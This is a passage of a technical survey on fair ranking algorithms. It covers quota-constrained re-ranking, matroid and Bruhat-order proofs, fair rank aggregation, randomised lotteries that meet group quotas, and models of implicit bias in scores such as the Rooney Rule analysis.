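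Wei and colleagues also offered a faster method, which finds the exact closest ranking by Spearman footrule distance, the total number of places the items move. This distance is never less than the Kendall tau distance and never more than twice as large. In the ranking 10, 6, 9, 5, 8, 7, for example, the items move ten places in total, twice the Kendall tau distance of 5. The ranking the method finds therefore has a Kendall tau distance at most twice the smallest possible.

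Later that year, Chakraborty and colleagues claimed to have a fast exact algorithm for any number of groups and any shares, with bounds on every prefix from a chosen length onwards. It applied the one-prefix rule to each of these prefixes in turn, from longest to shortest. This would have answered the open question, but in 2023 they withdrew the claim because of the rounding errors described earlier and kept the algorithm only for block lengths that need no rounding.

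### The gap in the 2023 proof

In July 2026, Ando and Yokoi reported that a step in the corrected proof needs more justification. The proof takes a compliant ranking that differs from the algorithm's output and swaps two items to bring the ranking closer to the original order. Chakraborty and colleagues had shown that such a swap respects the bounds on a single prefix, but relied on this result when several prefixes had bounds.

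A five-item example shows the problem. The original order is A1, A2, B1, B2, C, and group A may hold at most half of the first two places and half of the first four. The algorithm returns A1, B1, A2, B2, C. Another compliant ranking is A1, C, B1, B2, A2. It has C in its first four places, while the algorithm's ranking has A2, so the proof swaps those two items. But the swap restores the original order, which breaks the limit on the first two places because group A holds both.

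The theorem survives, because Ando and Yokoi prove it in a different way. Their proof also covers a wider class of bounds.

### Matroids and the one-pass method

The proof uses matroids, which are structures in which a greedy algorithm always finds an optimal solution. Call a partial selection of items viable if adding items can complete it without breaking the rules. The viable selections form a matroid if, whenever one is smaller than another, some item from the larger one can be added to the smaller one and leave it viable.

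As a result, there is always one complete selection whose highest-ranked item ranks at least as high as the highest-ranked item of any other permitted selection, whose second-highest item ranks at least as high as the other's second-highest, and so on. Minimums and maximums for disjoint groups in a single prefix always have this property.

When groups overlap, there may be no compliant ranking that is best at every place. In the earlier example of a two-place shortlist, an older man ranked first by score, an older woman second, a young man third and a young woman fourth. The shortlist needed a woman and someone under 25, so it could pair the older man with the young woman (ranks 1 and 4) or the older woman with the young man (ranks 2 and 3). The first pair has a better first member but a worse second member, so neither pair is best at both places.

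With several prefixes, the greedy method described earlier for nested groups can make all its selections in one pass down the original ranking, adding each item wherever the selection stays viable. In the six-item example, suppose the top two must include one protected item and the top four must include two:

| Item | Selection for the top two | Selection for the top four |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Added | Added |
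| 9 | Skipped, because a protected item is still needed | Added |
| 8 | Skipped | Skipped, because two protected items are still needed |
| 7 | Skipped | Skipped |
| 6 (protected) | Added | Added |
| 5 (protected) | Skipped, because the selection is full | Added |

The selection for the top two is 10 and 6. The selection for the top four adds 9 and 5, which leaves 8 and 7 for the last two places. Keeping each pair in its original order gives the ranking 10, 6, 9, 5, 8, 7, at distance 5. The 2023 block version doesn't cover this example because, with a 50% minimum and blocks of two, it would also require three protected items in the top six, and there are only two.

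The selections form a ranking only if each contains all the shorter ones. A flag matroid is a sequence of matroids, one for each constrained prefix, whose selections nest in this way for any original order. Any item that can join the selection for a shorter prefix must also be able to join the selection for every longer one.

### The Bruhat-order argument

To show that no other compliant ranking is closer, Ando and Yokoi use the Bruhat order, a way of comparing rankings that comes from algebra. One ranking is below another in this order if a series of swaps turns it into the other, with each swap moving an item above one that originally ranked higher. Every such swap increases the distance from the original, so a compliant ranking that is below all the others is the closest.

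Two rankings can be compared without looking for the swaps, by sorting the items in the same prefix of both by original rank and checking whether one ranking's items are at least as good in every place. Anders Björner and Francesco Brenti proved in 1996 that it is enough to check the prefixes where the next item originally ranked above the last one. In 10, 6, 9, 5, 8, 7, these prefixes are the first two items and the first four, because 9 follows 6 and 8 follows 5.

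The one-pass method keeps the original order between constrained prefixes, so an item can be followed directly by one that originally ranked higher only at the end of a constrained prefix. At those points, the method's selection is the best possible when compared place by place. Its ranking is therefore below every other compliant ranking and is the single closest to the original order. For example, the compliant ranking 10, 6, 5, 9, 8, 7 is at distance 6, one swap further than the method's ranking.

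### Which quotas the theorem covers

If disjoint groups have only maximums, the theorem applies as long as the maximums never decrease as the prefix gets longer. With two groups, a minimum for one sets a maximum for the other, so the theorem covers FA\*IR's tables. The list FA\*IR produces, followed by the leftover items in their original order, is therefore the closest ranking that passes FA\*IR's test, and it also has the highest DCG of those that pass.

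The limits on growth described earlier apply to three or more groups with minimums. They are stricter for nested groups, whose bounds must stay proportional to the prefix length. Ando and Yokoi show why with an example of nine candidates, of whom four are from one country, one is from elsewhere on the same continent, and four are from other continents. The top three must include one or two people from the country and two or three from the continent. Doubling these bounds for the top six gives two to four from the country and four to six from the continent.

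If the continent's maximum in the top six is lowered from six to four, and the original ranking lists the candidates in the order just given, the best top three is no longer contained in the best top six. The best top three has the fifth candidate and two people from the country. The best top six has all four people from the country, which uses up the continent's maximum and excludes the fifth candidate.

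The theorem also covers places reserved for eligible people. For example, the top of a list might have to include a minimum and maximum number of candidates for each of several departments. A person eligible for several departments counts towards only one. The condition on how fast the bounds can grow is the same as for disjoint groups.

Counting each person only once avoids the difficulty in the two-place shortlist. If one place is for a woman and the other for someone under 25, the young woman can fill only one of them and the older man can fill neither, so the two cannot be shortlisted together. The older woman and the young man are then the best pair place by place. However, this is a different rule, which suits an organisation filling distinct posts but not one that would accept a single person as meeting both requirements.

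Wei and colleagues studied a rule that requires exact proportional shares at every place. This rule is not always covered when there are three or more groups. Suppose their pool of three junior, four mid-career and five senior applicants has an original order that starts with two mid-career applicants, two seniors and a junior.

- The top three must include exactly one mid-career applicant, so the best selection is the first mid-career applicant and both seniors.
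- The top four must include exactly one junior, so the best selection is both mid-career applicants, the first senior and the junior.

The second senior belongs to the best top three but not to the best top four. Two compliant rankings of these five people then tie for closest, at distance 3. The theorem guarantees a single closest ranking, so it can't apply here, and it doesn't answer the question that Wei and colleagues left open.

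Outside flag matroids, greedy methods can also miss the closest compliant ranking. Ando and Yokoi give an example with twelve items and bounds on the top six and top eight. Choosing either the top six or the top eight first leads to a ranking at distance 21, but a compliant ranking exists at distance 20. They don't know how far beyond flag matroids a fast exact method could work.

### Combining several rankings

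There are often several original rankings. Fair rank aggregation means finding the compliant ranking with the smallest total distance from all of them. In the example from Wei and colleagues, four committee members each rank the twelve applicants. The combined ranking has a total distance of 34 without constraints and 46 when women and men must be in proportion at every place.

One way to get a compliant ranking is to correct each member's ranking separately, with a method that finds the closest fair ranking, and then keep the corrected ranking with the smallest total distance. The four corrected rankings here have totals of 56, 50, 56 and 52, so the method returns the second, whose total is about 9% above 46. Correcting the unconstrained combined ranking instead gives a total of 52.

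This method returns a ranking whose total distance from the members' rankings is at most three times the smallest possible for a compliant ranking. Suppose the best compliant ranking is at an average distance D from the members' rankings. Then at least one member's ranking is within D of it. Correcting that member's ranking moves it by at most D, because the correction is the closest compliant ranking and the best one is within D. The corrected ranking is therefore within 2D of the best one, so its average distance from the members' rankings is at most 3D.

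The argument works for any representation rule and any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the factor becomes c + 2 if the correction is approximate and can be up to c times as far from the original ranking as the closest compliant one. Wei and colleagues therefore get a factor of 3 with their exact method for several groups and 4 with their approximate one.

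*Improved Rank Aggregation under Fairness Constraint* (2025), by Chakraborty and three co-authors, lowers the factor to 2.881 for any fairness rule for which the closest fair ranking can be found quickly. When the bounds apply to only one prefix, the paper achieves a factor of 2 + ε, where ε can be made as small as desired. The algorithm first chooses who belongs in the top k, then orders the top k and the rest separately with a near-exact method for unconstrained rankings.

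The first step can use the formula for a single ranking, with average ranks in place of ranks. Suppose the committee's top four must include two women and two men. Amy has an average rank of 2.5, Molly and Park 3.5, Abigail 4.25 and Lee 5.25. The selection is the two best-ranked women, Amy and Molly, and the two best-ranked men, Park and Lee. Abigail is left out, although her average rank is better than Lee's.

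Choosing the top k this way adds a distance no greater than the smallest possible total, because the best ranking must also separate a compliant top k from the rest. Ordering the two parts adds at most slightly more than that minimum. Ando and Yokoi extend this result to any matroid constraint on one prefix, and the factor of 2.881 to all flag matroids.

### Why two rankings are already hard

Without constraints, combining two rankings is trivial because either one is optimal. Combining more can be NP-hard, and Péter Madarasi and Dominik Peters separately settled the last small cases, including three rankings, in 2026. Ando and Yokoi prove that with quotas, the problem is NP-hard for just two rankings, even when the groups are disjoint and only one prefix has bounds.

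Their proof again starts from three-dimensional matching and turns each triple into three items, one for each of its elements. The two original rankings list the triples in opposite orders but agree on the order of the items inside each triple. Two items from different triples therefore add 1 to the total distance whichever comes first. Two items from the same triple add nothing if they keep that order and 2 if they don't.

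Items that stand for the same element form a group, and the top of the list must include exactly one from each group. If a ranking reaches the lowest conceivable total, every triple is in order, so whenever a triple's last item is in the top part, its first two are too. The top part therefore consists of complete triples that cover each element once, and finding such a ranking would solve the matching problem. The proof needs one group for every element, so it doesn't show that the ranking problem is hard with only two or three groups.

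### Exact top-k lists with the footrule

The footrule distance makes some of these problems easier. In May 2026, *Fairness in Aggregation* gave the first fast exact algorithm for combining rankings into a compliant list of only k places. An item left off the list counts as if it were in place k + 1.

This algorithm's linear programme, like that of Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, could in principle split items between places. But its bounds apply only to the complete list of k places, and *Fairness in Aggregation* proves that in this case the best corners of the feasible region are always actual lists.

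For a full ranking, the paper lowers the approximation factor from 3 to 2. The algorithm first chooses a compliant top k, then arranges the remaining items as well as possible. The proof measures only upward movement, which is always half of the footrule distance. Upward movement in the chosen top k is at most that in the top k of the best compliant ranking. Among the remaining items, those also outside the best ranking's top k could keep their places from that ranking. The others were in its top k, so moving them down can't increase their upward movement. Total upward movement is therefore at most twice that of the best ranking.

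The researchers tested a slightly refined version on two datasets. In one, 25 experts ranked American football players. In the other, seven people ranked 268 films from eight genres, and each group's target was its share of the items.

| | Football players | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Above the best possible total | At most 1% | 2–3% |
| Below the total from correcting each ranking and keeping the best | 5–10% | 13–15% |
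| Below the total from a Kendall tau algorithm | 1–2% | 5–11% |

The Kendall tau algorithm in the last row is a practical version of the 2025 method, with a guaranteed factor of 18/7 (about 2.57) for Kendall tau distance. Measured by that distance, the researchers' footrule algorithm stayed within 2% of the Kendall tau algorithm and sometimes did better, although its guaranteed factor is a weaker 4.

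## Randomised rankings that always meet block quotas

The re-ranking methods described so far return one fixed order and normally keep each group in score order. Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues object that this is hard on people with nearly equal scores. Suppose two candidates on a hiring platform have the same skin tone and score 81 and 80. A quota by skin tone doesn't distinguish between them, so the second ranks below the first in every search. If only one fits on the first page, it is always the candidate with 81, although the one-point gap may be just estimation error.

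Any fixed order has this problem, because one of the two has to come first. The usual solution is to randomise the order, so that near-equal candidates each come first some of the time. In *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021), a person's chance of appearing in the top k must be at least φ times the probability that they truly belong there. If φ is 1 and a candidate has a 40% probability of being among the ten best, they must appear in the top ten at least 40% of the time.

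### Quotas on average and quotas in every list

A lottery over ranked lists meets a quota *ex ante* if it meets the quota on average, and *ex post* if every list it can produce meets the quota. *Optimizing Group-Fair Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Ex-Post Fairness* (Gorantla, Bhansali and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that meets a quota ex ante but not ex post. A platform tosses a coin and shows the ten best candidates from one group on heads and from the other on tails. Each group gets five places on average, but every list has ten people from one group and none from the other.

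Milder lotteries also miss. If a separate coin toss decides which group fills each of the ten places, the lists divide like this:

| Split between the groups | Share of lists |
|---|---|
| 5–5 | 25% |
| 6–4 | 41% |
| 7–3 | 23% |
| 8–2 or more uneven | 11% |

If a fair coin flip assigns each place in a list of ten to one of two groups, a quota of four to six places per group fails in 34% of lists. The standard deviation is √k/2 for a list of k places, or 1.6 places in ten. For lotteries that meet quotas only on average, Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues put the typical deviation at about √k, which is three places in ten. A deviation of √k is only 3% of the places in a list of 1,000, but it can break the quota in a list of ten. Drawing only from lists that meet the quota avoids this problem.

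### Sharing out the cost of a quota

In *Maxmin-Fair Ranking*, García-Soriano and Bonchi (2021) spread the losses that quotas cause by holding a lottery among rankings that meet them. In their example, four men rank 1st, 2nd, 4th and 5th by score, and four women take the other places. In every prefix of three or more places, each gender must hold at least half the places, rounded down. The closest compliant ranking moves the third man down one place and the fourth man down two, while the first two men keep their places.

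With a lottery over four compliant rankings instead, each man loses 0.75 places on average. No lottery can make the worst-off man's average loss smaller, because under the quota the men lose at least three places in total. (One of the printed rankings has its last two people in the wrong order; swapping them makes the figures add up.)

To find the lottery, the algorithm gives extra weight to the people who fare worst under the current mix, finds the best compliant ranking for those weights and adds it to the mix. García-Soriano and Bonchi tested this on the 1,000 highest-scoring men and 1,000 highest-scoring women in the 2009 Indian engineering entrance exam. With a minimum of about 30% women in every prefix, even the fixed ranking that was best for the worst-off person moved someone down 358 places. Under the lottery, the largest average fall for any person was 186 places, and DCG was 0.9%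 lower.

These figures are averages over many draws. A single draw can move someone down much further than 186 places, and it can rank a lower-scoring man above a higher-scoring one, because the lottery guarantees the order within a group only on average.

### Drawing the group counts at random

In 2022, Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis proposed a lottery for cases where scores are reliable within each group but not between groups. It needs only a ranked list for each group and a minimum and maximum for each group's count in the top k. They want the lottery to satisfy three axioms:

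1. Members of the same group always appear in their group's order.
2. Every combination of group counts within the bounds is equally likely, and no other combination ever occurs.
3. Given the counts and the places already filled, the next two places are as likely to go to groups A and B as to B and A.

Only one lottery satisfies all three axioms. It draws the counts uniformly from the allowed combinations, shuffles the group labels over the k places, and fills each group's places in score order. The third axiom forces the shuffle to be uniform. It makes both orders of the last two labels equally likely, and the proof then extends this upwards one place at a time.

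With two groups, ten places and a quota of four to six each, the possible splits are 4–6, 5–5 and 6–4, each with probability 1/3. Each group then gets any given place, including the first, half the time. In general, a group with a minimum of L and a maximum of U out of k places holds any given place with a probability between L/k and U/k. A fixed ranking can't do this because it always gives first place to the same group.

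Drawing the counts takes some care when there are more groups. Suppose three groups must each have two to five of the ten places, which allows twelve combinations. Drawing the third group's count uniformly from 2, 3, 4 and 5 would favour some combinations over others, so the algorithm first counts how many ways the other two groups can share the rest:

| Places for the third group | Ways to share the rest | Probability |
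|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3/12 |
| 3 | 4 | 4/12 |
| 4 | 3 | 3/12 |
| 5 | 2 | 2/12 |

If the draw gives the third group three places, the other two groups can share the remaining seven in four ways, each with probability 1/4. Every combination therefore has probability 1/12. A dynamic programme computes these counts in time proportional to k² times the number of groups. For long lists, a second algorithm is faster in practice. It picks a random point in the continuous region within the bounds and rounds it to whole numbers, so the draw is only approximately uniform.

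Under the second axiom, a group's average number of places depends on the bounds the designer sets. With a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 25 places in a hundred, a group with a 15% target gets 15 places on average. If there are two groups and the designer sets a minimum of 15 and no maximum, every count from 15 to 100 is equally likely, and the average rises to 57.5.

The quota also applies only to the top k as a whole. In the ten-place example, a single group fills the first four places in one list in fifteen. For bounds on several prefixes, Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis draw the list one block at a time, adjusting each block's bounds for the places already filled. They offer this as a heuristic and do not prove that it satisfies a version of the axioms.

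Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis drew 1,000 lists of 100 places from the German credit data and from the engineering exam, with bounds ten percentage points either side of each group's share of the data. The protected group held each place in nearly the same fraction of the lists, as the theory predicts. A rival method, fair ε-greedy, also avoids comparing scores between groups, but it picks a group at random only with probability ε and otherwise follows a fixed rule. Under that method, the protected group's chances varied sharply from one place to the next, and the group got more places than its quota required. The researchers judged their method's loss of utility to be small.

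The two candidates who scored 81 and 80 belong to the same group, so the first axiom keeps them in the same order in every draw of this lottery.

Gorantla, Bhansali and colleagues also randomise the order within groups. They draw the group labels in the same way, then fill each group's places with a Plackett–Luce model, which picks the next person with a probability that rises with their score. Members of a group with nearly equal scores then have nearly equal chances of being picked next, and every list still meets the quota. Because the model learns its scores with the quota in place, it usually ranked relevant items higher than methods that applied the quota afterwards. Training took 12 to 51 times as long as it did for the same kind of model without quotas.

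### Limits on each person's chances

Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues let the designer set limits on those chances directly. For each item and each fixed block, the designer chooses a minimum and maximum probability, C and A, that the item appears there. Each group also has a minimum and maximum count, L and U, in every block of every list. The task is to find the lottery over lists that maximises expected utility within both sets of limits.

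Their starting point is a linear programme. Let D(i, t) be the probability that item i is in place t. The programme maximises the sum of score × position weight × D(i, t), under these conditions:

- The probabilities for each place add up to 1, and those for each item add up to at most 1.
- Each item's probabilities over the places in a block add up to between C and A.
- Each group's probabilities over the places in a block add up to between L and U.

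The last condition controls only the group's average count. Whether each ranking meets the quotas depends on how the table of probabilities is turned into rankings. Earlier work, including that of Singh, Kempe and Joachims, used the Birkhoff–von Neumann method, which splits any such table into a weighted mix of rankings. The method matches items to places one to one, but doesn't take group membership into account.

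An example adapted from the appendix of Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues shows what goes wrong. Four items score 10, 9, 8 and 7. The 10 and the 7 belong to a group that may hold at most one of the first two places. Every item must reach the first two places half the time, and the 8 must come third half the time. With DCG weights, the linear programme gives this table:

| Item | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 |
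|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (group) | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| 9 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| 8 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 7 (group) | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |

The only way to split the table into rankings is an even mix of (10, 7, 8, 9) and (9, 8, 10, 7). The group gets one of the first two places on average, but it gets both in the first ranking, so half of all draws break the quota. As in the four-item example from Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, no lottery over compliant lists can produce the table. It is NP-hard even to decide whether a lottery can produce a given table while drawing compliant lists more than a given share of the time.

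### From places to blocks

The solution is to use the table only to decide which block each item goes in:

1. Solve the linear programme.
2. Add up each item's probabilities within each block.
3. Split these block probabilities into a mix of actual assignments of items to blocks, each of which meets the quotas.
4. Draw one assignment and sort each block by score.

Step 3 always works if the groups are disjoint or nested, because then no corner of the feasible region splits an item between blocks. In the example, the blocks are the first two places, the third and the fourth. Half the time the first block holds the 10 and the 9, followed by the 8 and then the 7. The other half of the time it holds the 8 and the 7, followed by the 10 and then the 9. In both cases the first block now has exactly one member of the group.

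The resulting lists, (10, 9, 8, 7) and (8, 7, 10, 9), have an average DCG of 21.99. The best lottery that meets all the conditions mixes (10, 8, 9, 7) with (9, 7, 8, 10) and averages 22.14, so the algorithm's average is 0.7% below the best possible.

### The utility guarantee

For blocks of k places and the usual DCG weights, the expected utility is at least this fraction of the best possible under the same constraints:

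(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_k) / (k·v₁),

where v_j is the weight of place j. A short argument gives the bound. Sorting a block by score is at least as good as shuffling it, and shuffling gives every item the block's average weight. No lottery can give an item more than the weight of the block's first place. The ratio of these two weights is lowest in the first block, where the weights fall fastest.

| Block size | Guaranteed share of the best utility |
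|---|---|
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 20 | 35% |

The 81% guarantee applies to equal representation of two groups, where blocks of two are enough because a page of ten is balanced if each pair of places has one item from each group. But pairs restrict the list more than a rule for the whole page would. The guarantee for blocks of ten is weak, though it improves when scores are close together. It rises to 90% if the best item scores at most 10% more than the worst.

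The algorithm performed much better in experiments than in the worst case. Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues tested it on synthetic data, Google image results for occupations with a strong gender imbalance, and chess players in four groups by race and gender, with blocks of 20, 10 and 8 places. It met every quota and every individual limit, and lost at most 6% of utility compared with the other algorithms. Their conclusion gives the same figure compared with a ranking without constraints. The Birkhoff–von Neumann version with average quotas produced some lists that broke the limits when the limits were strict. The greedy algorithm of Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi met the quotas, but because its ranking is fixed, it scored at least 0.8 on a measure of individual unfairness that runs from 0 to 1.

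However, candidates with nearly equal scores get only part of the similar treatment they were promised. The algorithm can give candidates who scored 81 and 80 similar chances of reaching the first page, but whenever both are on it, step 4 puts the higher scorer first. Shuffling the candidates within each block would fix this without affecting the quotas or anyone's chance of reaching a page. The utility guarantee would still hold, since its proof already allows for a shuffle, but the actual loss of utility would be larger.

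### Objections to lotteries

Applicants may resent losing a place to a lower scorer in a random draw more than losing it under a fixed rule. García-Soriano and Bonchi suggest publishing the full set of rankings with their probabilities, so that people can check their own chances, and then holding an open draw. This addresses the worry about hidden manipulation, but not the complaint that a better score should have been enough. That complaint is strongest when the gap in scores is large and reliable. The rule of Singh, Kempe and Joachims allows for this, because someone who almost certainly doesn't belong in the top ten is entitled to almost no chance of appearing there.

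Lotteries make most sense when there are many draws. If several companies search the same pool, a fixed ranking shows all of them the same people first, while a lottery can put different people first each time. With a single draw, as in university admissions, a rejected applicant knows only that the odds were fair. García-Soriano and Bonchi consider that valuable in itself, but Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis warn that random rankings can be risky and opaque in high-stakes decisions made only once.

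A reader also sees only one draw. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore measures the disparity between groups in each list and then averages the results. Some earlier work averaged the lists first, which shows no disparity in the coin toss between ten people from one group and ten from the other. Meeting quotas in every list solves this problem for groups but not for individuals, because each person is still either on the first page or not.

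Randomness can also waste the information in the scores. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) notes that a completely random order selects the same expected fraction of relevant candidates from each group, but selects few of them overall. It proposes a criterion for designing a single fixed ranking instead. In *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), by contrast, randomised decision policies improved fairness across the datasets without a substantial loss for the decision-maker, although these policies did not produce ranked lists.

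Ties are another way to treat near-equal candidates alike. Aledo and colleagues can put both candidates in one bucket of a ranking and still apply quotas from the top down. This works for a committee that can discuss tied candidates together, but a search page has to show one of them first.

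## What a loss of utility means when scores are biased

Nearly all the losses of utility so far were computed from the same scores that produced the original ranking. If those scores underrate the protected group, the figures are misleading. The argument for this has three steps:

1. The observed scores understate the protected group's true quality.
2. Utility computed from those scores therefore overstates the cost of a quota.
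3. A suitable quota can raise latent utility, which is utility computed from true quality.

Suppose that in the six-item example the protected items' scores are only 0.6 of their true quality. The items that score 6 and 5 are then really worth 10 and 8.33. This table gives the latent DCG of three lists, identified by their observed scores:

| List | Scores accurate | Protected scores at 0.8 of true quality | Protected scores at 0.6 of true quality |
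|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 8, 7 (score order) | 22.69 | 22.69 | 22.69 |
| 10, 9, 8, 6 | 22.26 | 22.91 | 23.99 |
| 10, 6, 9, 5 | 20.44 | 21.92 | 24.40 |

The list 10, 6, 9, 5, which seemed to lose 9.9% of utility, gains 7.5% when the factor is 0.6. This is the best possible result, because the list has the four best items in order of true quality. If the scores are accurate, the same quota does lower utility by 9.9%. At a factor of 0.8, it still lowers utility by 3.4%, while the milder quota produces the best possible list, 10, 9, 8, 6.

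Step 2 therefore follows from step 1 by arithmetic. Correcting the scores raises the value of each protected item, so moving these items up reduces utility by less than it seemed to. It can still reduce utility, however, and step 3 depends on the size of the bias and the strictness of the quota.

### Whether scores understate a group

There is good evidence that people's judgements can be biased in this way. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) cites research in which committees gave female and minority candidates less credit for the same achievements. *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness* (Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues, 2023) lists several user studies, including one in which people gave higher ratings to career search results that fitted stereotypes. But these studies don't give the size of the bias in any other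 set of scores, which can't be measured without the true values.

The survey by Zehlike and colleagues describes two opposite assumptions about the missing values. "What you see is what you get" treats scores as nearly accurate, while "we are all equal" attributes any difference between groups' scores to biased measurement. In 2015, white test-takers averaged 534 on the mathematics part of the SAT and black test-takers averaged 428, but the scores alone can't show which assumption is right.

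The SAT could also measure students' current preparation accurately while understating what they would achieve after equal schooling. Whether that counts as bias depends on whether the ranking is meant to reward preparation or potential.

### When one reserved place raises quality

Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled the Rooney Rule, which the National Football League adopted in 2002 and which required teams to interview at least one minority candidate for head coach. In the model, a committee chooses finalists from a majority and a minority group. Candidates' true potential follows the same power law in both groups, with a probability of t^−(1+δ) that it is at least t. When δ is small, a few candidates are far better than the rest. The committee estimates majority candidates' potential correctly but divides minority candidates' potential by a bias factor greater than 1.

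The rule changes the outcome only if every finalist would otherwise come from the majority. The committee then replaces its lowest-ranked finalist with its highest-ranked minority candidate.

Take two finalists and a committee so biased that it ranks every minority candidate below every majority candidate. If the best majority candidate has an expected potential of z, the second-best has z·δ/(1 + δ). With r minority applicants for each majority applicant, the best minority candidate has about z·r^(1/(1+δ)). The rule therefore raises expected quality when

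r > (δ/(1 + δ))^(1+δ).

At δ = 1, the second-best majority candidate is worth half as much as the best, and r must exceed one quarter.

With a milder bias, being passed over is itself evidence that a candidate is weaker. For δ = 1 and two finalists, the formula in Kleinberg and Raghavan gives these thresholds:

| Minority applicants per 100 majority applicants | The rule raises expected quality if the committee sees less than |
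|---|---|
| 100 | 54% of minority candidates' true potential |
| 50 | 35% |
| 25 or fewer | No bias is large enough |

These conditions are demanding, but other assumptions relax them. If the rule helps with a given number of finalists, it also helps with one more. If potential has an upper limit, the groups are equally large, and the committee rates even the best minority candidates clearly below that limit, the rule helps in any sufficiently large pool. In such a pool, the top candidates from both groups are all close to the limit, and the best minority candidate is on average slightly better than the second-best majority candidate.

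The model can also be used to estimate bias from past hiring. Suppose a firm hires one person a year from equal numbers of applicants and chooses a minority candidate in four years out of twenty. The most likely bias factor is 2 if δ is 1, but only 1.4 if δ is 3. Both estimates attribute the whole gap to bias because the model assumes that the groups are equally good.

### When prefix minimums recover the best ranking

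*Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) extends the model to ranked lists. The protected group's observed scores are its true values multiplied by a factor β between 0 and 1, as in the six-item example. The paper proves that for any set of true values, some table of minimums makes the best ranking by observed score also the best by true quality, whatever β is.

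The table is built by counting each group's members in every prefix of the best true ranking. With the factor at 0.6, this requires one protected item by place two and two by place four, which is the table that produced 10, 6, 9, 5. The method works because a common factor doesn't change the order within a group, so giving each place to the right group also gives it to the right item.

If the bias varies within the group, this no longer holds. Suppose the protected item that scores 6 is worth 6, but the one that scores 5 is worth 10. The list 10, 6, 9, 5 then has a latent DCG of 22.59, slightly less than that of the score order. A quota for the group cannot move the item that scores 5 above the one that scores 6.

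The table also depends on the true values, which are unknown. Celis and colleagues therefore assume that both groups' true values come from the same continuous distribution. Ranking by true value then puts the group labels in random order, as in the hypergeometric model, so the protected group's average share of each prefix equals its share of the pool, whatever the distribution. This suggests using its share of the pool as the minimum for each prefix, which doesn't require knowing β.

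Suppose 500 men and 500 women have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the scores understate the women's by 30%. About 150 men score above 0.7, the highest score any woman can get, so the top hundred are all men, with an average true value of 0.90. Taking the fifty highest scorers from each group raises the average to 0.95, the same as choosing the best hundred people by true value. If the scores matched the true values, the quota would barely lower the average, because about half of the top hundred would be women anyway.

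Celis and colleagues prove that, when values are evenly spread and positions have DCG weights, a proportional minimum comes close to the best latent utility in long lists. The gap shrinks roughly with the square root of the list's length, so the theorem guarantees little for a page of ten items.

They also ran simulations based on the 2009 Indian engineering entrance exam. They treated the exam scores as true, then cut women's scores to a half or a quarter. For lists of 100 drawn from a pool of 1,000, minimums for women up to their share of the pool raised latent utility. When scores were not cut, only very high minimums reduced it much. Because the researchers added the bias, the simulations test the remedy and not whether such bias exists.

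In another simulation, they assumed that the exam slightly underrated women, and raised women's scores until their average matched men's. With 10,000 places to fill, a minimum of between 11% and 19.4% women raised the average quality of those admitted, and 15% was best. A proportional minimum, about 25%, lowered average quality despite the bias in the scores, probably because men's scores were still more spread out (a standard deviation of 52, compared with 42 for women), which left more men among the very highest scores. Equal averages alone therefore do not justify a proportional quota in selective rankings.

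### Later versions of the model

*The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* considers repeated decisions, in which a panel may become less biased after seeing how well the people it selected perform. *Centralized Selection with Preferences in the Presence of Biases* (2024) adds several institutions and candidates' preferences among them. Quotas at each institution largely preserved fairness in whether candidates got places they wanted, but a single quota across all institutions did not.

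The same paper also considers bias that makes the disadvantaged group's scores less precise but not lower on average. Step 1 of the argument is then false for the group as a whole, though many of its members are still underrated. *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations* (2025) studies two institutions whose judgements may be correlated, so a candidate underrated by one may have little chance at the other.

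Another approach is to correct the scores. Vardasbi and colleagues estimate the bias factor by assuming that both groups have the same distribution of true relevance. They apply this assumption to many searches pooled together rather than to each search separately, so the groups can differ in true relevance in any one search but not overall. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* studies how to recover a ranking from biased comparisons between pairs of people. It checks the results against true skill scores, which a real employer would not have.

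### Attention instead of places

A different objection is that quotas count places in a ranking, when places matter only because of the attention they attract. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define an item's exposure as the weight of its position, averaged over all the rankings that a randomized procedure might produce, and compare the average exposure of each group.

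In their example, three men have relevance of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts the men first. With DCG weights, the average exposure is 0.71 for men and 0.39 for women, so a difference of 0.03 in relevance gives women 45% less exposure. (The paper says 30%, which is close to the absolute difference of 0.32.)

A block quota can leave a similar gap. Each of these lists has five protected items in a block of ten:

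| List | Protected share of exposure, DCG weights | Protected share of exposure, weights of 1/place |
|---|---|---|
| PPPPPNNNNN | 65% | 78% |
| PNPNPNPNPN | 55% | 61% |
| NPNPNPNPNP | 45% | 39% |
| NNNNNPPPPP | 35% | 22% |

Singh and Joachims offer two main standards for exposure. The first gives each group equal average exposure, regardless of relevance. The second makes each group's average exposure proportional to its average relevance. In a version of their example, the first standard lowered DCG by 0.4%, but it would lower DCG by about a fifth if the women's relevance were only 0.01 to 0.03.

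*Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) applies proportionality to individuals over a series of rankings. Its algorithm keeps running totals of each person's attention and relevance, then reorders each new ranking to reduce the differences between the two totals without letting NDCG fall below a set limit. In a list of only two candidates, with scores of 81 and 80, the higher-scoring one would rank first in about 51% of searches under DCG weights.

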